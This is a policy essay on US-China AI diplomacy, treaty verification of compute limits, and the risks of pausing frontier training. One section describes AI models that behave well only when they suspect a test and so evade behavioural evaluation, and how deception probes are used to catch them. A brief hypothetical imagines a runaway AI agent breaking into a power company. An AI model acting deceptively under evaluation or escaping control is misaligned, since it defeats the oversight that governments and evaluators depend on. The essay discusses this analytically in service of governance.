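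The risk of embarrassment probably gives Beijing a reason both to stop breaches that foreigners have found and to hide those they haven't. Closing an illegal factory in Shandong makes the government look competent, while admitting that it had let an epidemic spread would have made it look incompetent.

Even if Xi means to keep a promise, a bureaucracy that is divided over AI has to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in Washington, where no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risk.

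Five cases are too few to tell four possible causes apart, and anyone who looks for a pattern after learning the results will find one. The selection of cases is also skewed. Famous breaches get more attention than routine compliance, which makes China look worse than it is, but undiscovered breaches are left out, which makes it look better. I put more weight on the details of how each promise failed than on how many failed.

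### The American record

The United States has also kept some commitments poorly and abandoned others. The Chemical Weapons Convention required it to destroy almost 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents by an extended deadline of 2012. It finished in July 2023, eleven years late, under international inspection. Presidents of both parties continued the work, which was expensive and dangerous.

The United States behaved much worse over Iran. In 2015 it joined China and other powers in agreeing to lift sanctions if Iran limited its nuclear programme. Trump pulled out in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran had accepted intrusive inspections and received very little in return.

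American AI companies have also retreated from commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Such retreats are easy to spot because all four have published safety frameworks, whereas outsiders couldn't tell if a Chinese company had moved a threshold it never published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave some companies 0% on one commitment and concluded that companies should disclose how they keep their promises in a form outsiders can verify.

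In these cases the United States was late or withdrew openly, while China denied breaking its commitments. Two cases can't establish a national pattern, and they would not include any breaches the United States kept secret. If the difference is real, it matters for AI. A country relying on an American promise would risk losing it after an election, but would at least know when that happened. China's leader has no term limit, so its promises might last longer, but a country relying on one might not find out for years that China had stopped keeping it.

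Neither government's word would be enough for a slowdown lasting a decade. Beijing's unreliability therefore weakens the case for deferring to it much less than it would if Washington were reliable, but Washington's unreliability doesn't make Beijing's promises any more trustworthy.

### Which AI promises to rely on

Other countries could reasonably rely on some Chinese AI promises without inspecting anything. If Beijing promised to keep a certain model's weights private, an official release would be obvious within hours. The training places and weather-warning systems that Xi has offered are also easy to count. Promises that serve China's own interests, such as keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches or helping to stop terrorists who use AI, are fairly safe to rely on too. But no government should give up much in exchange for them, since China would probably act that way anyway.

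Promises about what smaller Chinese companies will do resemble the CFC-11 case. Beijing may want to stop the sale of AI hacking tools, as its proposed export controls suggest, and still fail to control hundreds of sellers. Foreign governments could help by telling Beijing about the sales they find, but they should not assume that each one is Chinese policy.

A promise to limit secret training runs is very different, because keeping it could prevent China from leading in AI, a breach would happen inside a data centre, and the offender might be a company or agency that Beijing was relying on to win. Other countries have no equivalent of the air station at Gosan to detect a breach, and would have to create one by inspecting chips or by some other means. Until they do, nobody should slow AI development because of such a promise alone.

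Beijing's promises to report accidents deserve a more mixed response. If China told Kenya that a Chinese AI model had escaped from a laboratory, Kenya should believe it, because a government has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. But if Beijing reported nothing, Kenya could not conclude that there had been no accident. In January 2020, for example, Chinese laboratories had information about the new coronavirus that other countries badly needed and had not yet been given.

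McGuire is harsher in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, where he expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The hacking case supports him on pressure, since Xi made his promise while Washington was preparing sanctions. But once Washington has imposed every available penalty, Beijing risks no further punishment by breaking its word, so a threat to tighten chip controls would work only if Washington were also willing to loosen them when China complied.

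## Checking an agreement instead of trusting a government

Nobody would need to defer to the Chinese or American government if both accepted the same limits and inspected each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear missiles, although neither trusted the other to comply without inspections.

The most detailed plan for doing the same with AI comes from the American institute MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty with numbers and commentary. They acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign it.

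### MIRI's draft treaty

The drafters think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and that nobody can predict how much training would produce it. They would therefore stop training well before the point where they expect danger:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
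| New model, less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ceiling was already too low for some 2025 models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals, one with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and two with 10²⁷. Supporters of a ceiling therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

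A limit on training fails if either side can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. That is optimistic, and the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

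The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. People could keep using existing models, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run all this, including the inspections. Both would have to agree before it acted, and either could overrule the council's technical staff. Both governments could feel cheated. The drafters say America would give up its technological lead, but a Chinese official might complain that freezing everyone's models preserves it.

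The rules on surprise inspections have a serious flaw. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Council approved by consensus. Read literally, this lets China and the United States each veto inspections of their own sites. A veto would itself look suspicious, but a treaty meant to replace trust shouldn't give a country that power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse surprise inspections, although nobody has yet requested one.

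Other countries would benefit much less from the draft treaty than the United States and China, which would run it. Kenya could sign, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could amend the treaty without Kenya's consent. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If they worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage or bomb their data centres as a last resort. Washington and Beijing would inspect each other instead of deferring to each other, but Kenya would have to defer to both. That is probably safer than deferring to either alone, since each would block rules that favoured the other. But the two could still agree on rules that suited only them.

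The drafters do not expect anyone to sign all this immediately. They describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Their governments start tracking chips.
2. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful AI systems and warn each other before large training runs.
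3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works out how to build superintelligence safely and how to cope with problems such as mass unemployment.
6. The world builds superintelligence, with monitoring still in place.

The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. Neither government has accepted a limit on its own labs' training.

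### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose a Chinese company declares that it is using 20,000 chips to run an existing chatbot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a claim into four parts. Inspectors need to know that the chips are running the chatbot, that the rules allow it, that the site isn't also doing something else, and that the company has no undeclared site. Someone who wanted to cheat would choose whichever part was easiest to get around, so good cameras in the declared building would achieve little if the company had an undeclared one elsewhere.

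Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. But both are cheap and available, as are the records of chip sales.

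### Following the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre. This would show how many chips a country was getting and who had them, but not what the chips were being used for.

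Some of this is already possible without a treaty. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

The records are weakest in China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Foreign records don't cover those, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To comply with the treaty, Beijing would have to declare chips that the United States says should never have reached China, and it would want a promise that nobody would confiscate them. The drafters suggest that governments could buy the smuggled chips or let the owners keep using them in monitored buildings, which seems a reasonable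 concession in return for finding them.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Satellites are the closest equivalent in AI to the air-monitoring stations that exposed China's illegal CFC-11 emissions, because they can observe a country without its permission. How well they work depends on the size of the site.

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second never runs at full speed, partly because it has to wait for data from other chips. At 40% use it completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10²¹. The number of chips needed is therefore:

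10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling, the site needs roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per chip, which would bring the total to 32 megawatts.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a site this size needs rows of cooling towers or very large chillers, which look odd beside a fairly compact building. It also needs a substation and heavy power lines. In one small test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

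Electricity records could help too, if the power company or the government shared them. Unlike most businesses, a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so the records can only suggest where to look. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm about AI training.

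A site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could be fully confident of finding one that a state had deliberately disguised. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for about thirty sites like the one in the example. That is only a rough upper limit on what might be hidden, and it isn't evidence that anyone is hiding anything. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more than academics can.

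But verification would not need to find everything. A secret site with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to finish the same run. If nothing else changed, a treaty could tolerate quite a few such sites.

Unfortunately, other things do change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ run with much less:

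| Years from now | Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

Within two years, the site would be too small for the satellite test to detect. At around one megawatt, its cooling equipment would look much like a hotel's or a supermarket's. A patient developer could also use fewer chips for longer. This is the main reason the drafters want to restrict research, although they say they dislike the idea.

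Research is much harder to observe than training. Scher cites a study that found around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring, so a small team with legal equipment could make a discovery that moved everyone down a row in the table.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually want to test its discovery on a big cluster, which would give inspectors an advantage. Scher suggests checking the code of every training run on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. That would not stop a government with a large secret site, which he considers the hardest problem.

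### Inside the data centre

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the sales records and check that nobody has moved them. This needs the host's permission but no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

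In the draft, if inspectors can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off. This is crude but reliable, because anyone can check that a machine has no power. It would also be very expensive for a company with millions of customers, so both sides would have good reason to develop a better method.

One option is to attach measuring devices to the outside of the chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so recording network traffic can help distinguish the two. Power sensors can show whether the chips are working harder than the declared task requires. Inspectors can also repeat a random part of a declared training run on their own machines and check whether they get roughly the same result.

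Companies would not want foreign inspectors to copy their models while doing this. Baker and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies the machines, so it can trust the results. The country under inspection controls what information leaves the cluster, which might be only a "pass" or "fail".

None of this is ready to use against a government determined to cheat. The most thorough traffic recorders would require manufacturers to redesign parts of the hardware around the chips, and a precise system might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. Even then, someone could hide a small training run within the readings' margin of error. Ansari reports that software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it.

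Features inside the chips could reveal much more. A chip could keep a signed record of every program it ran, or refuse to run a program without a licence. But its owner has physical possession of it and plenty of time to find a weakness, and hardware security has often failed, even against students with laptops. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a reliable on-chip meter would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips would take another four years. If the work began now, it would finish between 2032 and 2034. Ansari concludes that the devices most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

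The drafters thought they could mostly leave the monitoring of running models for later. In 2025 they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence, so letting people run them seemed fairly safe. But by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI did much of the work of building its successors. Inspectors would now have to know what running models were working on, which the drafters consider much harder than spotting a new training run.

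### Beijing and the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the US government had just agreed to let the company sell it there again. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator did not publish evidence of one.

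The accusation was convenient for Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry behind it had some basis. A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the methods their treaty might use, and mention that the two countries could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's clusters. A Chinese general would see an American-designed off switch in a Chinese data centre as a weapon, just as an American general would if Huawei had designed a switch for an American one.

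Baker and colleagues regard untrusted suppliers as one of the most severe problems with checking chips from the inside. Devices attached to the outside are more promising because they don't have to come from whoever made the chip. Engineers from both countries could agree on one simple, public design and use it in each other's data centres as well as their own. Each side could take apart random samples to look for anything that isn't in the design. If the devices had no internet connection, neither government could easily use them to spy or to send a command to thousands of chips at once.

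This would be a very different offer from the one Beijing complained about, under which only America would do the monitoring and only chips in China would be monitored. Beijing might still refuse, since foreign sensors in Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with "digital sovereignty". But a government that says it wants equal rules would find it harder to refuse equal inspections than American ones, and its response would at least show how much of its objection was about fairness.

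### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a secret site, a false declaration or a banned experiment. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. A whistleblower programme requires private contact with inspectors and protection afterwards, but no new technology. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The American financial regulator's programme, which Scher suggests as a model, has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

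Interviews could also catch staff who didn't intend to reveal anything, if their stories didn't match. But interviews work badly against good liars, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable.

A government can undermine inspections that rely on staff by choosing a small group of loyal people and watching them closely. Such inspections would also work less well in China than in the United States. Employees of American labs already criticise their employers in public, but an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret Chinese military cluster would have to be extraordinarily brave, even if the treaty promised protection. Washington could therefore reasonably worry that whistleblowers would expose only American cheating. As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors will also have fewer people to question.

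Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, follow money and recruit informants, and they don't need permission to do so. Scher considers intelligence and whistleblowing the best ways to detect secret projects. But agencies rarely publish their evidence because they fear losing their sources, and most countries have no way to find a hidden data centre in China.

Baker and colleagues suggest that such countries could rely on Washington to catch Chinese cheating and on Beijing to catch American cheating, since each would gain by exposing the other. If both governments said that the other was complying, Kenya would therefore have good reason to believe them. An accusation from Washington alone would be less reliable, because Kenya would again have to judge the word of an adviser with its own interests. In 2003, for example, the United States wrongly said that Iraq was hiding weapons of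 mass destruction. Only inspectors on the ground could settle such a dispute, which is another reason not to let the accused country keep them out.

### Counting chips does not make a model safe

Even perfect monitoring of compute would show only how much training took place, not whether the resulting model was dangerous. Two models trained with the same number of operations can behave quite differently, and Baker and colleagues say that complying with a technical rule doesn't guarantee that the rule achieves its purpose.

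Testing the model also has limits. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) discusses tests that examine what a model does, such as asking it for dangerous help or giving it a chance to cheat. These tests can show that a model has an ability when it displays it, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would leave the same record as one that always behaves well. Some current models can tell tests from real use.

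Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If only 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet good enough to settle the question alone.

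Probes also need access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually lack. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are an exception, because anyone with enough hardware can examine them. Examining them reveals nothing about a more powerful model that a Chinese company has not released, but outsiders cannot examine the leading American models this way.

These limits affect some agreements much more than others. MIRI's ceiling is extreme, but it would be easier to check than a treaty that allowed any model that passed a safety test. The ceiling bans everything above a certain size, so nobody has to prove that a model is safe. The safety-test treaty would seem more moderate, and most governments would probably prefer it, but its inspectors would have to determine whether each model is safe, which Seth and Sankarapu say nobody can yet do.

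### How much trust each check replaces

| What outsiders can do | What they no longer have to take on trust | What they still do |
|---|---|---|
| Study sales records and satellite images | Whether there are very large, undisguised sites | What those sites are doing |
| Follow every new chip from the factory | How fast a country is adding compute | Older and smuggled chips |
| Inspect declared sites and attach sensors | Whether those sites are training large models | Hidden sites and small experiments |
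| Talk privately to staff and use good intelligence | Some of what a government is hiding | Projects run by a few loyal people |
| Test a model with access to its weights | Whether it has the abilities they tested for | Hidden objectives, and models they never see |

Which rows of the table a country needs depends on what it is deciding. A Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot needs mainly the last row, and if the model is open-weight, it doesn't have to rely on Beijing for that. An American president considering a long pause would need almost everything in the table, because one large hidden site could end the United States' lead. Sales records, satellites and inspectors, all of which exist today, might be enough for a short pause limited to training runs that need tens of thousands of chips.

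All of these checks replace trust in a government's word, but they do much less to replace trust in its judgement. Inspectors could confirm that every Chinese lab had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, but not that 10²⁴ was the right limit. If each had a veto, the United States and China could argue about the limit without either deferring to the other. Kenya would still have to accept whatever they chose, unless it had a vote on the Council and its own evaluators.

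## What deference would do to the US-China race

If Washington halted frontier training at Beijing's request, China might stop too, or it might continue and take the lead. Nobody can yet inspect Chinese labs well enough to be sure they had stopped. How soon China could take the lead depends on how far behind it is now.

### The size of the gap

The capability gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months, and it may be smaller on some tasks. In August, Kimi K3 trailed only two Anthropic models on the Vals Index, and Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, two months after Anthropic launched that model. But these comparisons cover only announced models. American labs also have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap is probably wider.

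The compute gap is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American one's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

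With 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the Huawei site would need about 14 months for a training run that took Colossus 2 one month. This compares only two sites, and a Chinese lab might be able to spread a run over several. Algorithms also keep improving. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a lab that waited a year could train an equally capable model at the Huawei site in about five months.

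A shortage of compute probably hurts a leader more than a follower. A follower can copy methods that already work and train on the leader's outputs, while a leader has to run many experiments that fail. So if American labs stopped, Chinese labs might catch up within months but take much longer to pull ahead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them, AsiaOne reports. He has an interest in saying so because he is defending the export controls, but Epoch AI's figures also suggest that China is behind.

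### Renting American chips abroad

The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy, with a licence, is the H200, a step below the company's best. Until November, however, a Chinese lab could rent time on better chips in another country, such as Malaysia, without importing anything.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator may have to choose between its Chinese customers and easy access to new chips.

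Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast may be exaggerated, since a Chinese lab would like Washington to reconsider. A licensing rule also may not cut off all access. But if the forecast is roughly right, about half the release speed of one of China's best labs depends on remote chip access that Washington can influence.

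Beijing wants these controls lifted. If Washington deferred to Beijing on both chips and training, it would stop its own labs while speeding up China's. Anyone who wants America to slow down should therefore treat the two requests separately.

### Is China racing?

What China would do during an American pause depends on what it wants from AI, and observers read its aims in three ways.

Amodei's argument assumes that China is racing to build superintelligence, or would if it could. Some evidence supports this. In 2017 China's cabinet set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Moonshot has evidently been renting as much foreign computing power as it can use. If the assumption is correct, Chinese labs would keep working through an American pause, and Beijing would probably give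 them more money and chips because winning would then look possible.

On another reading, China is content to be a fast follower. Its labs spend far less than American ones and release comparable models some months later, often for anyone to download. American agencies accuse the labs of training on the outputs of American models. If America paused, a fast follower would close most of the gap and then slow down too, since it would have nothing new to copy.

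The remaining possibility is that Beijing cares mainly about putting AI to use. The government aims for 90% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030, and Xi urged other countries at the Shenzhen summit to adopt AI more widely. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If adoption is the main aim, a pause in frontier training would change little in China. Factories and hospitals would keep installing existing models, and Chinese companies would win customers from American ones without necessarily building anything more dangerous.

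The readings overlap, and different people in China probably fit different ones. Liang may want AGI while the planning agency wants better factories. The evidence is also often ambiguous. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, which might suggest that it isn't racing. But a country preparing for a long race might also order few, to build up its own chip industry, and labs that could rent better chips in Malaysia had little reason to buy H200s. The new rule makes renting harder, so if Chinese orders for the H200 jump now, the labs wanted the computing power all along.

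China's current behaviour is also an uncertain guide to what it would do in a pause. China is behind and short of chips, so it makes sense for it to follow American labs. If those labs stopped and Chinese labs caught up, China's leaders would have to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether to go first, and they may not yet know what they would choose.

### How long could America afford to stop?

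A simple model shows how much the length of the pause matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that whoever builds a certain very capable system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if they build it immediately, and that safety work reduces the risk by the same proportion each month:

risk after t months of safety work = 20% × e^(−t/12)

Six months of work reduces the risk to 12.1%, and twelve months reduces it to 7.4%. America is six months ahead of China, so it can stop for six months, use that time for this work, and still build the system first, whatever China does. This is roughly Amodei's policy of slowing down only by the length of the lead.

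Now suppose that Beijing asks for twelve months. If China stops too, America builds the system after a year of safety work, and the risk is 7.4%. If China races on, it builds the system first with no safety work, and the risk is 20% again. When p is the chance that China reciprocates, the expected risk of the longer stop, in per cent, is:

7.4p + 20(1 − p)

At even odds this comes to 13.7%, so America would do better to stop for only six months. If we count accidents alone, the longer stop is better only when p is more than about 62%.

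That figure depends heavily on the size of the lead:

| American lead | Risk if America stops only for the length of its lead | Chance of reciprocation needed to justify twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.6% | 35% |
| 6 months | 12.1% | 62% |
| 9 months | 9.4% | 83% |

A country with a smaller lead needs less trust in its rival to cooperate, because it can do little safety work on its own and so has less to lose by gambling on cooperation. If chip controls widened the American lead to nine months, the United States could do more safety work without China's help, but it would also be less willing to trust Beijing in order to get more time than that.

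The required chance does not depend on the starting risk, because halving the risk halves all three outcomes, but it does once someone also cares who leads. Suppose an American official regards a Chinese lead as being as bad as 10 extra percentage points of accident risk. The failed pause then counts as 30 instead of 20, and the required chance rises to 79%. If the official thought the starting risk was only 2%, the required chance would be 96%. Two people who agree entirely about Chinese intentions can therefore disagree about a pause because one worries more about accidents and the other about Chinese power.

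Verification has the opposite effect. If America discovered within the first six months that China was still training, it could fall back on the shorter stop and build the system before China did. The table shows the chance of reciprocation America would need for a twelve-month stop, given its six-month lead:

| How bad a Chinese lead is, in points of accident risk | No verification | 50% chance of catching a breach in time | 80% chance |
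|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 79% | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 85% | 74% | 54% |

If inspectors were certain to catch a breach in time, America would lose nothing by trying the longer stop, even if it expected China to cheat.

The chance that China holds back during the American pause, p, depends on which of the three readings of Beijing's aims is right. Suppose someone finds the readings equally likely and puts p at 10% if China is racing, 60% if it is following and 90% if it mainly wants applications. The average is 53%, which is too low to justify the longer stop without verification. With a 50% chance of catching a breach, 53% is high enough for someone who counts only accidents, but still too low for the official who gives a Chinese lead a weight of 10 points.

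The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a Chinese lab that raced ahead would learn nothing from a year of American safety work. If American labs published enough of that work to reduce the risk of a Chinese system from 20% to 16%, the required chance would fall from 62% to 45%. This is a good reason to share safety research with a rival that might not keep its word, as long as the research does not also help the rival build the system faster.

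America also doesn't have to commit to twelve months at the start. It could pause for six, watch what China did, and then decide whether to continue the pause. The 62% would then apply to what America believed after half a year of satellite pictures and intelligence reports. In practice it would have to decide before the six months were up, because no lab could restart a huge training run overnight.

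America would learn very little about p from Beijing's request, because Beijing would ask America to stop whether it planned to stop too or to overtake America. Beijing could make the request far more convincing by pausing its own labs first and letting inspectors confirm the pause.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and did not mention a pause in any of their announcements on AI. At their Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI, but the most visible results were about trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes one of them, a "Board of Trade" to choose goods for tariff cuts.

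Trade officials then took charge of AI as well. Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

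Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Users of that line would have recognized a missile launch, but the two governments have not said what counts as an AI incident.

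The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing promised it "in" November. The difference in names matters only if the two sides mean different systems. For example, China might want to report a problem with an ordinary chatbot when American officials think the channel covers only the most advanced models.

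Reactions to the Washington summit varied. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), he saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as a sign that both sides wanted stability to outlast the leaders' personal friendship.

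Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Neither exchange would slow AI development, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

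EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Beijing's public summary did not list Bessent's topics. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a runaway Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, for example, Washington would need to know within hours whether anyone had sent it, and a message from Beijing would help only if the Americans believed it.

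Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The content of the guardrails is therefore unknown. Bessent's one specific point was the promise to keep people involved in military decisions, which Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention. The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin that day, but that meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

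It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a date for it, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared since. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If there was no separate session, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set for themselves on AI.

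### Deference, bargaining or neither?

None of this is deference, because Washington has not let Beijing decide anything about American models, and it tightened the chip rules in the week of the summit. Trump moved from reluctance about guardrails in September to approving of minimal ones in November, possibly because of his talks with Xi. But on the day he approved of them, he said publicly that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

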